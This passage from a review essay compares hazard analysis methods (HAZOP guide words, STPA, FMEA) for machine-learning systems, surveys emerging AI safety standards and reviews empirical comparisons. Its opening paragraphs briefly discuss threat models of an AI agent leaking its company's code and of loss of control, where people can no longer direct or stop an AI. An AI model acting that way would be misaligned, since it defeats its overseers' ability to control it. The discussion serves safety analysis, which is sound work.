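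Mylius prefers STPA to HAZOP and FMEA because the safety of a deployed model depends on interactions among many parts, including filters, monitoring tools, human reviewers and incident procedures. Engineers may miss these interactions if they examine each part separately. STPA's control diagram also shows people and organisations alongside software. In a trial analysis of an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might leak its code, Mylius found causes ranging from a software bug to commercial pressure to delay a shutdown.

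Two papers take a similar approach to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that commands with the wrong timing or duration may be especially hard to deal with, because AI can act much faster than its human controllers. It also notes that a loss can occur even when every component in the control loop works properly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the deployed model. A company could violate this constraint by installing a more capable model, even if every safeguard still worked as built. This problem would be hard to find in a HAZOP that examined the safeguards and the model as separate nodes.

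Mylius makes several recommendations to developers:

- Describe the hazard analysis method in the published safety framework, so that outsiders can judge the company's claims about risk.
- Run a pilot study if no structured method is in place. One or two people would analyse a single threat, compare the results with the company's existing list of risks, and record the cost.
- Share analyses, definitions and common components with other companies, perhaps through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum.
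- Try the method on other threats, and on a real system with information from its developers.

Someone who already works in system safety could learn enough for the pilot within a few weeks. Mylius answers the objection that STPA is too expensive by citing a study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

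This is a good argument for using a structured method, but a weaker one for choosing STPA. Mylius mainly compares STPA with unstructured workshops and does not run a HAZOP on the same system. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes and would also make it easier to hand part of the work to language models. Guide words seem least suitable for the organisational causes. It is hard to see which node and attribute would lead a team to commercial pressure unless its diagram already included the company's managers.

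### What defenders of guide words reply

Molloy and McDermid accept that STPA has merit for a whole vehicle but prefer a flow-based model for sensing. A perception system mostly passes on information and issues few commands, so STPA's questions about commands do not fit it well. Guide words such as "late" and "intermittent" apply directly to the system's outputs. Molloy and McDermid also found STPA limited when a driver and a car share control, although engineers can extend its models to cover this case.

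This is a sensible division of work. In the docking example, STPA identifies backing away inside the dock as dangerous, and perception guide words can then help the team list the ways the robot might misjudge whether it is inside.

The HILLS paper, by Qi and colleagues, defends HAZOP as easier to conduct and clearer to communicate than STPA. Ease matters when a team includes operators and ML engineers who have never done a safety analysis, since they can understand "no data" or "wrong label" immediately. But the group's view seems to have shifted. Their DeepSTPA paper, published a year later, calls STPA "arguably more effective for complex systems". It also rates DeepSTPA, which adds detail to ordinary STPA, as slower and more difficult.

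Scenarios can limit the number of combinations. Molloy and McDermid apply their guide words to one scenario at a time. They also choose a fairly high level of detail and skip a word that repeats an earlier result. For the underwater robot, a team could begin by separating the nodes that depend on the operating mode from those that do not. Data collection, labelling, hyperparameter setting and model deployment need only one review. The other seven nodes need one for each of the four modes. The total is then

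(4 × 3 × 8) + (7 × 3 × 8 × 4) = 96 + 672 = 768

deviations instead of 1,056. If the team examined only the docking mode in detail, the number would fall to 264 again.

The team will not find hazards in situations it chose to leave out. Scenarios can also make the problem worse, as they did for Bagschik and colleagues' unmanned motorway vehicle. They help only when somebody selects a few of them well, and the team needs a separate way to check that selection.

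Reusing old analyses may save more time. Molloy and McDermid point out that aircraft makers keep lists of known hazards for standard functions and extend them when a design changes. The Airbus A380's steerable landing gear, for example, added the hazard of touching down with the wheels out of line. Car makers could share a similar list for functions such as cruise control and lane centring. But the list would describe how the function affects the car, and two networks that perform the same function may fail on different images.

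### Hazards and model tuning

The inner-ML level of HILLS, where the nodes are parts of the neural network, deserves separate criticism. One row in its worksheet reads as follows:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Feature extracting |
| Deviation | Wrong extracting |
| Latent hazard | Wrong outputs |
| Cause | Unsuitable kernel size setting |
| Mitigation | Match the kernel size to the dataset size |

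The kernel is a small window that a network layer slides across the image to pick out features such as edges. Developers choose its size before training.

This row contains no hazard by Leveson and Thomas's definition, which requires a hazard to describe the whole system. They class even "brake failure" as a possible cause. They do allow for badly tuned controllers, but treat the tuning as part of a loss scenario that starts from a dangerous command. HILLS uses the looser category of "latent hazard", but "wrong outputs" is too vague even for that, because it does not specify which objects the network gets wrong or when the mistake would matter.

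The mitigation is ordinary tuning advice, and it is doubtful because a suitable kernel size depends more on the scale of the features in the images than on the amount of data. Developers would normally compare several designs and keep the one that performs best on test images, with or without a HAZOP. Ordinary tuning would also normally address the problem in a neighbouring row, that a high learning rate can leave some units permanently inactive.

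The row could become a safety finding if the team connected it to a particular danger. To use invented figures, suppose the dock's mooring lines are 10 millimetres thick and the robot's camera image is 1,000 pixels wide and covers five metres. Each pixel then covers 5 millimetres, so a line is two pixels wide. If the network's early layers shrink the image eightfold, each cell covers 40 millimetres, and the line fills only a quarter of a cell's width. The network may lose the line, and the robot may get tangled in it. The average accuracy could still look excellent because lines are rare in the test images.

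This version leads to a testable requirement that the robot must detect a 10-millimetre line from five metres away. But the useful step was asking which objects could harm the robot, and a team could do that at the system level without mentioning kernels. The network's design is one of several possible causes of a missed line, and a lack of mooring lines in the training data might be more likely.

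This problem comes from the level of detail in the analysis, so replacing guide words with STPA does not solve it. DeepSTPA lists an oversized kernel as an unsafe control action, although kernel size is a fixed setting, not a command issued while the car is moving. Its recommended requirements for another fault inside the network include data augmentation and experience replay, which are standard training techniques.

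Qi and colleagues reasonably argue for looking inside the network because operational failures alone may not reveal their root causes. They suggest that explainable-AI tools could show which layer contributed most to a wrong output, and that teams could apply HILLS to recordings after an accident. This would make the inner-ML level useful for diagnosing a known failure. When a team is looking for hazards in advance, though, it mostly adds rows that an ML engineer would deal with anyway, and a long list of them could distract the team from the few that matter.

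## How much the new AI safety standards already cover

The older software standards barely cover labels, training data or attacks on a model's inputs, and HILLS and similar methods were developed to fill that gap. Since about 2020, standards committees and regulators have been writing AI-specific documents that partly fill it, covering data, training, robustness and monitoring in some detail. But most of these documents depend on a list of hazards that the developer produces under another standard. If a hazard is missing from that list, the new checks on data and models may miss it too.

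### Status in December 2026

Developers must obey regulations, but they have to meet the requirements of a voluntary standard only if a customer, contract or regulator requires it. Guidance is only advisory. Nothing in this table is binding yet.

| Document | Field | Status | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions, any industry | Published January 2024 | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | The same | In preparation, in three parts | Voluntary requirements, guidance and examples |
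| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published December 2024, due for revision | Voluntary |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Aircraft and air traffic systems | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |
| NPA 2025-07 | European aviation | Proposal, November 2025 | None yet |
| UL 4600 | Self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products | Published | Voluntary |
| AMLAS and SACE | ML components and autonomous systems | Published | Guidance |

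The broadest document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards published the identical text under the same title in 2024.

TS 22440 will turn this advice into requirements that developers can comply with. BSI says that the existing general functional safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt, and that a joint group from the international committees for AI and functional safety is writing the new series. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for use with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 2, outlined in BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, is guidance. Part 3 contains examples, and the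 project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that it was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

The main document for cars is ISO's PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full standard, and it already lists this one as due for revision.

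Sources give different publication dates for the aviation standard, ED-324 / ARP6983, apparently because the schedule slipped. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation from August, gave a target of June 2026. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and a second was due in March 2026. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the working group's page, listed the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December. Three supporting reports, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027.

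EASA is the only body in the table that could turn its text into binding rules. It published its proposal on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It plans to write a general framework first, then "acceptable means of compliance" (methods it accepts as one way to meet a rule), and finally changes to the rules for particular areas of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March, that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would follow.

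UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is built around an assurance case. It lists topics the case must address and leaves the choice of methods largely to the developer. AMLAS, the York process for ML components, and SACE, its counterpart for whole autonomous systems, also help developers build an assurance case. AMLAS covers the steps from safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment. SACE also covers the operating context, and can supply the safety requirements that AMLAS starts from.

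### Where the hazards come from

PAS 8800 puts hazard and risk analysis outside its scope and leaves them to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specialised vehicle standards. A carmaker that adopts it still needs a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle and can use a HAZOP for that.

The aviation draft is similar. SAE International and EUROCAE state that developers must still carry out a functional hazard assessment. The assessment also determines whether they can use the new standard, which covers nothing above Level C. If the assessment misses a severe consequence, a developer could apply the standard to a function outside its scope.

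A developer also has to find out what could go wrong inside the AI system, and the new documents offer more on this. PAS 8800's clause on safety analysis of the AI system covers analysis techniques and the use of test results. An annex gives a worked example of STPA, and its headings in ISO's August 2024 draft follow the method's usual four steps. The annex is informative, so a developer can choose another method.

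TR 5469 recommends HAZOP by name. It describes a fault model, which is a simplified list of the ways each element of a system can fail. The developer starts from a description of the design, identifies the failure modes of each element "by a guide word method such as the HAZOP", and then simulates or analyses their effects. For machine learning, the report lists four matters for the fault model to consider:

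- the datasets for training, validation and testing;
- the model;
- the learning process;
- the connection between the ML life cycle and the safety life cycle.

The first three resemble the lower levels of HILLS. The report therefore supports the idea of applying guide words to how developers build a model. But it mentions HAZOP in only one sentence, as an example, and gives no guide words for ML and no worked case. It also suggests FMEA for the training process and a version called classification FMEA for perception.

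TR 5469 adds that applying a fault model to every element ensures completeness at the model's level of abstraction. That guarantee covers only the faults included in the model. If a detector's fault model contains only "missed object" and "false object", a team can apply it to every element and never consider that the detector might find an object too late.

### Data

The most useful part of TR 5469 for a HAZOP team is a set of four checks that link hazards to data. Suppose the team has found that a car may fail to detect a person crossing the road at night. The report would have the developer ask:

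1. Do the datasets contain people crossing at night?
2. Do the test data cover all reasonable variations of that situation, such as different clothing?
3. Are there enough test images, and are they diverse enough?
4. Does the detector give stable results when the image changes in ways that a person would consider unimportant?

For the second check, the report suggests combinatorial testing, a technique from ordinary software. Take three attributes: lighting (day, dusk or night), what the person is pushing (nothing, a bicycle or a pushchair) and clothing (light or dark). There are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. A set of nine can include every pair of values, such as "night" with "bicycle" and "night" with "dark clothing". But "night" and "bicycle" then appear together only once, and the clothing in that case may be light, so the set could leave out a person in dark clothing pushing a bicycle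 at night. A team that considers this combination dangerous has to add it deliberately.

All four checks begin with the hazard analysis. If nobody has thought of people crossing away from a crosswalk, the first check does not require images of them, and the dataset can pass without any. TR 5469 recommends real-world testing partly because it can reveal hazards the analysis missed.

The report also suggests giving rare but serious events a larger share of the data, in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. This would help with the underwater robot's mooring lines, but only if somebody has already identified them as a danger.

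PAS 8800 devotes a clause to data, which sets out a dataset life cycle of safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. The safety analysis takes up about six pages, more than any other stage. A carmaker that follows PAS 8800 would therefore have to analyse its datasets, whether or not it used guide words. HILLS had proposed analysing datasets two years earlier.

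In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also includes labelling and the representativeness of the data in its approach to AI assurance. To judge whether data are representative, developers first have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, known as the operational design domain. Werner, Christensen and colleagues build their own framework around this definition in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. AMLAS has similar requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of data.

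### Training and robustness

TR 5469 warns that training can introduce errors even when the dataset is well designed, and advises developers to reduce these errors during training as well as test for them afterwards. It suggests keeping the model as small as other objectives allow, testing it on data independent of the training data, and using techniques that make it less likely to memorise examples.

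According to the report, treating a HAZOP worksheet as a list of separate repairs is also a problem, because retraining a network to fix one row can change its answers on others. For example, adding images of cyclists at night for one row may make the network worse at detecting pedestrians in rain, which belongs to another row. The team therefore has to recheck the other rows after each round of training.

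For robustness, TR 5469 recommends searching for small changes to an input that make the model's output unstable. Developers can find these changes by generating adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. Developers should also check where the data came from, in case an attacker has tampered with it. The HILLS guide word "perturbed" leads to much the same measures.

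The August 2024 draft of PAS 8800, the car document, has headings for hyperparameter tuning and robust learning in an annex of example measures. Developers can therefore find advice there on wrong training settings, but the annex does not require anyone to look for them. The aviation draft leaves information security out of its first issue, and EUROCAE plans a separate report on it. The draft also covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. These limits would exclude an underwater robot that learned its manoeuvres by reinforcement learning.

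EASA's guidance is moving faster on this point. The rulemaking builds on the second issue of its concept paper, which covers only machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. According to EASA, the proposed third issue adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules instead of learned weights.

One annex of TR 5469 goes through the software techniques in IEC 61508 and accepts most of them for AI, but it covers only what the report calls Class I technology, which developers can build and review under the existing standards. The only technique it rejects outright is stateless design, in which a program keeps little or no memory of earlier events. It keeps structural coverage, although it notes that the measure reveals less than it does for traditional code and that covering the range of possible inputs can be difficult. The camera network in the report's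 automotive example belongs to Class II, for which a developer cannot show compliance directly and has to justify a set of safety properties instead. The annex is therefore not evidence that these techniques work for a pedestrian detector.

### Safeguards and monitoring in use

TR 5469 prefers a system that can tolerate a failure of the AI to one that depends entirely on a better model. It describes three arrangements, which designers can combine:

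- a conventional backup that takes over when a monitor detects a problem;
- a supervisor that keeps the AI's commands within safe limits;
- several AI models whose outputs the system compares.

Each arrangement has weaknesses. A monitor that relies on the model's own confidence can fail because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence, as the report notes. A limit that is too simple can prevent the AI from doing its job. For example, a rule that keeps the underwater robot two metres from every object would also keep it out of the dock. Several models may fail together, as Chambers warned, so the report suggests separate teams, labelling rules and training data.

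The report also classifies AI by how it is used. Level A1 covers AI that can make automated decisions in a safety-related system, while Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly. If developers cannot test an A1 component convincingly, they could redesign the system so that the component becomes Level C. Adding a conventional emergency brake to a car with learned perception could achieve this, if the brake alone provides all the risk reduction that the safety case needs. A HAZOP could help show whether the two systems are really separate, for example by applying the guide words "no" and "late" to the signals they share.

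TR 5469 recommends collecting incident data after a system's release and using them to improve the tests. It also recommends that developers decide in advance which events will require a change to the model and what they will do when one occurs. PAS 8800 has a full clause on operation, covering field data, retraining, revalidation, renewed approval and periodic review of the assurance argument. EASA's approach includes monitoring, and UL 4600 calls for developers to track measurable indicators of whether the safety case still holds.

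Chambers's guide word "drift" therefore describes a problem that the newer documents already tell developers to watch for. Guide words can still help if the team applies them to the monitoring. With "late," the team might find that engineers review field data only once a year, and with "part of," that cars report collisions but not near misses.

### Six deviations checked against the documents

The next table lists four deviations from HILLS and two from Molloy and McDermid's perception guide words. "Search" means the document calls for developers to look for the deviation or run an analysis that should reveal it. "Control" means it gives only a related measure, and "silent" means it leaves the deviation out. TR 5469 only recommends its measures.

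| Deviation | TR 5469 | PAS 8800 | ED-324 / ARP6983 | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Control: test data with correct answers | Probably search: dataset safety analysis | Control: data quality | Control: labelling |
| Incomplete data | Search: data for each hazard and its variations | Probably search: dataset safety analysis | Control: data quality | Control: representative data |
| Perturbed input | Search: inputs that make the model unstable | Control: robust learning | Silent on attacks: first issue excludes security | Control: robustness tests |
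| Wrong training setting | Control: FMEA of the training process | Control: hyperparameter tuning | Control: development process | Unclear |
| Late detection | Control: backup must still be able to reach a safe state | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Intermittent detection | Control: stable results for similar inputs | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The table's TR 5469 column is based on the report's clauses on verification, safeguards and methods. ISO charges for the full text of PAS 8800, so that column is based on the public introduction and contents list, and on headings from the 2024 draft. The aviation column is based on the committee's 2025 presentation of a draft that may have changed since, and the EASA column is based on EASA's 2026 conference paper. "Unclear" means that these sources are not enough to decide. The table does not rate UL 4600, AMLAS, SACE or TS 22440 (still in preparation).

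The largest change from the older standards is in the data rows. Incomplete data, which was hard to fit under the older software clauses, now has a place in every column. The new standards also address wrong labels and perturbed inputs much more extensively, although attacks remain outside the scope of the first aviation standard.

This coverage is recent. Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, compared other standards and guidelines with the objectives then planned for the aviation standard. Only three covered more than half of those objectives. Using the aviation project's own list as the basis for comparison favoured that project, but the result still shows how little the documents overlapped when Qi and colleagues published HILLS that year.

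The standards cover late and intermittent detection less well. TR 5469 says a monitor should act while the system can still reach a safe state, and it keeps the older techniques for checking response times. Neither measure deals directly with late recognition. A detector can process each image within the time limit and still need two seconds of images before it recognises a pedestrian.

The stability check has a similar weakness. It compares results for similar inputs, which may reveal a detector that changes its answer when the image shifts slightly. But a developer could run the check on single images and never examine how the detections change over time. In the Tempe crash, the repeated changes of class were dangerous because each one erased the pedestrian's earlier positions, a problem nobody could have found by looking at the classifier alone.

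Committees may have good reason to leave these two deviations out of a document about AI components. How much delay is acceptable depends on the car's speed and brakes, so the limit has to come from an analysis of the vehicle. PAS 8800 relies on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for that analysis. Analysts still have to ask about delay there, and the guide words "late" and "intermittent" are an easy way to make sure they do.

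### Searching where a document states only an objective

Many of the new documents, including PAS 8800, are goal-based. According to PAS 8800, its committee considered detailed requirements for the process or the product impossible because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. The document therefore concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project.

"The labels are correct" is a typical objective. A developer might meet it by having two people label each image according to written instructions and measuring how often they agree. A HAZOP team could treat the labelling of a video as a node and ask different questions:

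| Guide word | Question about the labels | Possible effect on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Other than | Do annotators label people pushing bicycles as cyclists? | It expects them to move like cyclists |
| As well as | Do they label reflections as people? | It reports people who are not there |
| Part of | Do they outline only the visible part of a half-hidden person? | It misjudges how far the person extends into the lane |
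| Late | Do they start labelling a person only when the whole body is in view? | It learns to ignore people who are just stepping out |
| Intermittent | Do they skip frames in which something briefly hides the person? | Its detections come and go |

The "late" row shows how a developer can meet an objective and still have a dangerous dataset. If the instructions tell annotators to wait until the whole body is visible, two careful annotators will get a perfect agreement score. The detector will also score perfectly on test data that follow the same instructions. But the car may still react late to a child who steps out from behind a van. A check that uses the instructions as its standard of correctness cannot find this fault, because the fault is in the instructions.

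An experienced data engineer might ask the same questions without guide words, and the dataset safety analysis in PAS 8800 may prompt some of them. Guide words would be most useful to a developer who has been told only to show that the labels are accurate. Using them also gives the team a record of the questions it considered, which an objective alone does not provide.

Guide words are less useful when developers know what to look for but cannot measure it. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen, 2025) reports criticism that developers can verify some of EASA's proposed objectives only by experiment, and others not at all. A HAZOP could help choose the conditions for an experiment, but it could not determine how many images of children stepping out from behind vans are enough, or verify an objective for which no test exists.

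## Whether guide words find hazards that other methods miss

Few researchers have compared guide words with another way of working, which is necessary to show that guide words find hazards engineers would otherwise miss. Case studies such as HILLS, which have no comparison group, show only that a team can use the method. The best direct evidence comes from two experiments on ordinary software. Guide words helped reviewers find a larger share of the problems in the pages they read, but slowed them down so much that they probably found fewer per hour. No similar experiment on a learned component appears to exist.

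### A year-long HAZOP of computer vision

The largest early study, *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015), applied guide words to computer vision in general, rather than to one product, to find out which situations a set of test images should include. The researchers preferred HAZOP to FMEA and fault trees because it requires little initial knowledge of the system and because they considered guide words a strong source of inspiration. They did not try the other two methods for comparison.

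Their model of a vision system follows information from the scene to the program's output through seven nodes: light sources, the medium the light travels through (such as air or fog), single objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm that extracts information from the camera's digital data. A "visual hazard" is anything that causes a loss of information along the way. This is much broader than a hazard in the usual sense, since a blurred image may never lead to harm.

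The researchers gave the seven nodes 52 attributes in total. They used 17 guide words, made up of the seven basic HAZOP words and ten entries for space and time. This produced 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. At least three people worked through each node and then compared their results. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, writing in *ERCIM News*, nine computer vision experts took a year to complete the analysis. The final list had 947 entries, because some combinations had several meanings. Here are four of them:

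| Node and attribute | Guide word | Deviation | Visual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object: texture | No | The object has no texture | The program cannot match points on its surface |
| Objects: reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The program takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
| Objects: positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | The program confuses one object with another |
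| Camera optics: aperture | Where else | Reflections inside the lens project the aperture's outline | The program takes the outline for an object |

Zendel and colleagues write that the guide words led analysts to interpretations that would otherwise have been hard to find. That is plausible for the aperture reflection, which few people would think of unprompted. But the researchers had no comparison group working without guide words, so they could not test the claim.

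### How much the test datasets covered

The researchers then used the list to assess test data for stereo matching. A stereo-matching program finds the same point in images from two cameras and uses the shift in its position to calculate its distance. Six computer vision experts, some new to the list, went through all 947 entries. They judged 289 relevant to the task and 552 irrelevant, and they could not assess the other 106 from the images alone.

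They then looked for the 289 relevant hazards in three widely used datasets. The two Middlebury datasets show indoor scenes, while KITTI shows roads. The annotators had to mark each hazard at least once in each dataset where it appeared. The last column gives the number of hazards found divided by 289.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of relevant hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
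| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

The newer Middlebury set contained many more hazards than the older one despite having fewer images, so a dataset's size is a poor guide to how demanding it is. All three datasets lacked many effects caused by multiple light sources, the medium or the sensor. A developer could use these gaps as a list of images to collect, which is probably the project's most practical result.

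The percentages do not measure safety, because they give a common shadow the same weight as a rare reflection. They also depend on how the list was drawn up. If the experts had divided "poor lighting" into ten entries instead of three, the coverage figures would have been different for the same images. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger hope that developers could choose "the right 100 km" of driving instead of testing over a million. To do that, a developer would need to know that the list includes most of what goes wrong on real roads, which a coverage figure cannot establish.

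### How six programs performed on the hazards

To check whether the marked hazards really caused trouble, Zendel and colleagues ran six stereo-matching programs on the datasets. They counted a pixel as wrong if the program's calculated shift was off by more than two pixels or missing altogether. They then calculated

error ratio = error rate inside the marked areas ÷ error rate over the whole image.

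A ratio of 1 would mean that the marked areas were no harder than the rest.

| Program | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD block matching | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.17 |
| Census block matching | 1.83 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| Semi-global block matching | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.84 |
| Cost-volume filtering | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.29 |
| PatchMatch | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| Cross-scale cost aggregation | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.05 |

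All 18 ratios are above 1, with an average of about 1.6. The researchers also placed boxes of the same size at random positions in the images. Error rates in these boxes were close to those for the whole image, so the small size of the marked areas did not explain the difference. In the team's later analysis, the overall difference was statistically significant, but the difference for cross-scale cost aggregation alone was not.

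The KITTI results are less reliable than the others. The correct distances for that dataset came from a laser scanner, which measured poorly on many of the same reflections, transparent objects and dark surfaces that caused trouble for the cameras. It covered 46% of the pixels overall and only 37% in the marked areas, so the scores leave out some of the hardest places.

The experiment shows that experts using the list could point to areas where stereo matching performs badly, but not that they needed guide words to do so. Most of the hazards they found involved too much light, too little light, surfaces without texture, or objects that hide one another. People who work on stereo vision already know these problems well, so a group without the list might have marked much the same areas.

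The test also had no images for at least 122 of the 289 relevant entries. The three datasets contain at most 34 + 57 + 76 = 167 different hazards, and fewer if any hazard appears in more than one dataset. The missing entries are probably the less familiar ones, where guide words would contribute the most. In addition, none of the six programs uses a trained neural network.

Zendel (2023), in *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, extended this work to tasks that neural networks now usually perform. Zendel used the hazard list, which had grown to more than 1,000 entries, to create WildDash, a dataset and public benchmark for programs that label every part of a road scene. It includes difficult images chosen with the help of the list, as well as "negative" tests, which use images outside a program's intended task. WildDash 2 enlarged the dataset to the size of ordinary training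 datasets, and a classifier helped to pick out images likely to contain hazards. The thesis shows that developers can turn a HAZOP into test data on a large scale, but it does not compare those data with images that experts chose without guide words.

### Two experiments with a control group

Software researchers in Poznań, Poland, did make such a comparison, though for ordinary software. They tested H4U (HAZOP for Use Cases), in which a reviewer applies guide words to a use case, a step-by-step description of how someone uses a program. The reviewer looks for events that would interrupt the normal sequence, such as a customer trying to pay with an expired card. H4U has eleven guide words and three attributes: input and output data, data stored in the system, and time.

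The researchers removed all such events from a specification with 33 use cases and 156 steps, then gave each reviewer an hour to find as many as possible. Half the reviewers used H4U, and the others worked in any way they liked. Eighteen students took part in one experiment and 82 professionals in another. The researchers had to discard the results of 18 professionals, many of whom had been interrupted by their jobs.

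The researchers pooled all the valid events that anyone had found. For each reviewer, they then took the pooled events in the steps that person had reviewed and calculated the share that the person had found. The last column below multiplies this share by the reviewer's speed, which gives the number of events found per minute if every step contained exactly one event.

| Reviewers | Method | Share of events found | Steps per minute | Share × speed |
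|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | No guide words | 17% | 2.23 | 0.38 |
| Students | Guide words | 26% | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Professionals | No guide words | 15% | 1.77 | 0.27 |
| Professionals | Guide words | 19% | 1.04 | 0.20 |

In both groups, guide words increased the share of events found, and both increases were statistically significant. This is the clearest evidence that guide words can help people notice things they would otherwise miss. But the students using them covered only about 38 steps in the hour, while the other students covered about 134. By a rough estimate, reviewers without guide words found more events per minute in both groups.

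Thoroughness usually matters more than speed in a safety review, so the slower method may still be the better choice. But the experiments do not separate the effect of the guide words from the effect of spending longer on each step. Reviewers without guide words could have used the extra time to reread the specification. A second reading would find less than the first, but nobody measured how much less.

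The results are also harder to apply to machine learning because the scoring excluded many of the deviations that matter most for a learned component. The researchers counted an event only if the software could detect it, since software cannot respond to a condition it does not detect. For this and other reasons, they rejected 1,593 of the 4,024 events that reviewers proposed, including one in which a system displays the wrong form. A detector that confidently labels a pedestrian as a vehicle makes the same kind of error, because nothing inside the system signals that the output is wrong.

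The guide words also differed greatly in usefulness. "No" accounted for about 48% of the valid events that reviewers found with H4U, and "as well as" for less than 1%. Reviewers tended to find similar events with "early" and "before", and with "late" and "after". With a shorter list, reviewers might therefore find almost as many valid events in less time.

A later program used a catalogue of event types instead of guide words and identified about 80% of the events, compared with less than a third for either manual method. Engineers who already have good records of past problems may find more with a catalogue than with guide words. Guide words are more likely to be useful for new kinds of system, which have no catalogue yet.

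### Comparisons with STPA and other methods

Several researchers have compared HAZOP or similar methods with other hazard analysis methods, but none of the comparisons below measures how many real hazards each method found on its own.

The paper whose title is closest to this question is *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021). It considers all four methods for a car's automatic emergency braking system. (FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, looks at how normal variations in several functions can combine to cause an accident.) Sun and colleagues evaluated the methods with a theory of technology acceptance, which tries to explain why people adopt a tool, for example because they expect it to be useful and easy. This can help a company choose a method that its engineers will use, but it cannot show which method finds more hazards, since engineers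 may like a method that misses many. Sun and colleagues also discuss combining the methods.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2016) used a stronger design but did not include HAZOP. Twenty-one students applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA covered more distinct software safety requirements, but analysts with little experience took longer to use it. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. As in the Polish experiments, the method that found more was also slower, so part of its advantage may come from the extra time. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compared those two methods in a case study, also without HAZOP.

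Expert ratings are quicker to produce but give even less evidence about which hazards a method finds. In *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025) assessed 15 methods for analysing the shore-based centres from which people monitor and control automated ships. They asked whether each method could address hazards from data links, from displays and controls, from the human operator, and from functional insufficiencies. Only HAZOP, STPA, fault trees and Bayesian networks were marked as suitable, or extendable, for all four.

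A mark in that table means a method supports the category or someone has extended it to do so. Neurohr and colleagues state that they did not assess how well each method covers a category. HAZOP's mark for functional insufficiencies refers to work on a separate method that combines parts of HAZOP and fault trees. The table can help a team rule out unsuitable methods, but it gives no reason to choose HAZOP over STPA.

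The mammography-robot study by Stefanakos and colleagues looks more promising because it records whether SHARD's guide words, STPA or both led to each change in the robot's requirements. Counting the entries gives these totals:

| Requirements | SHARD only | STPA only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 original requirements, all revised | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 new requirements | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 7 |

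Guide words found nearly twice as much as STPA, mostly because the researchers applied SHARD first and then deliberately left out of the STPA the technical faults SHARD had found. The totals are therefore little evidence of what each method would have found alone.

The records also understate the overlap. The revised requirement to check the patient's wellbeing before each exposure appears only under STPA, but the SHARD worksheet also lists "patient wellbeing not checked" as a high-hazard deviation, with a recommendation for a mandatory check before each new step. Stefanakos and colleagues believe that either method alone would probably have left some hazards hidden. They may well be right, but testing this would require two separate teams to each analyse the whole procedure.

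### Whether two teams would find the same hazards

If different teams produce very different lists of hazards with the same guide words, a comparison between one HAZOP team and one STPA team may only show which team was better. There is little published evidence on how much these lists vary. Zendel and colleagues had several people analyse each part of their model before merging the results, but their paper does not report how much the separate lists overlapped.

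The Polish experiments suggest that individual lists differ a lot. A professional using guide words found 19% of the known events on average. If people found events independently of one another, two such reviewers would have only about a fifth of their findings in common. A group of four would together find

1 − (1 − 0.19)⁴ = 57%

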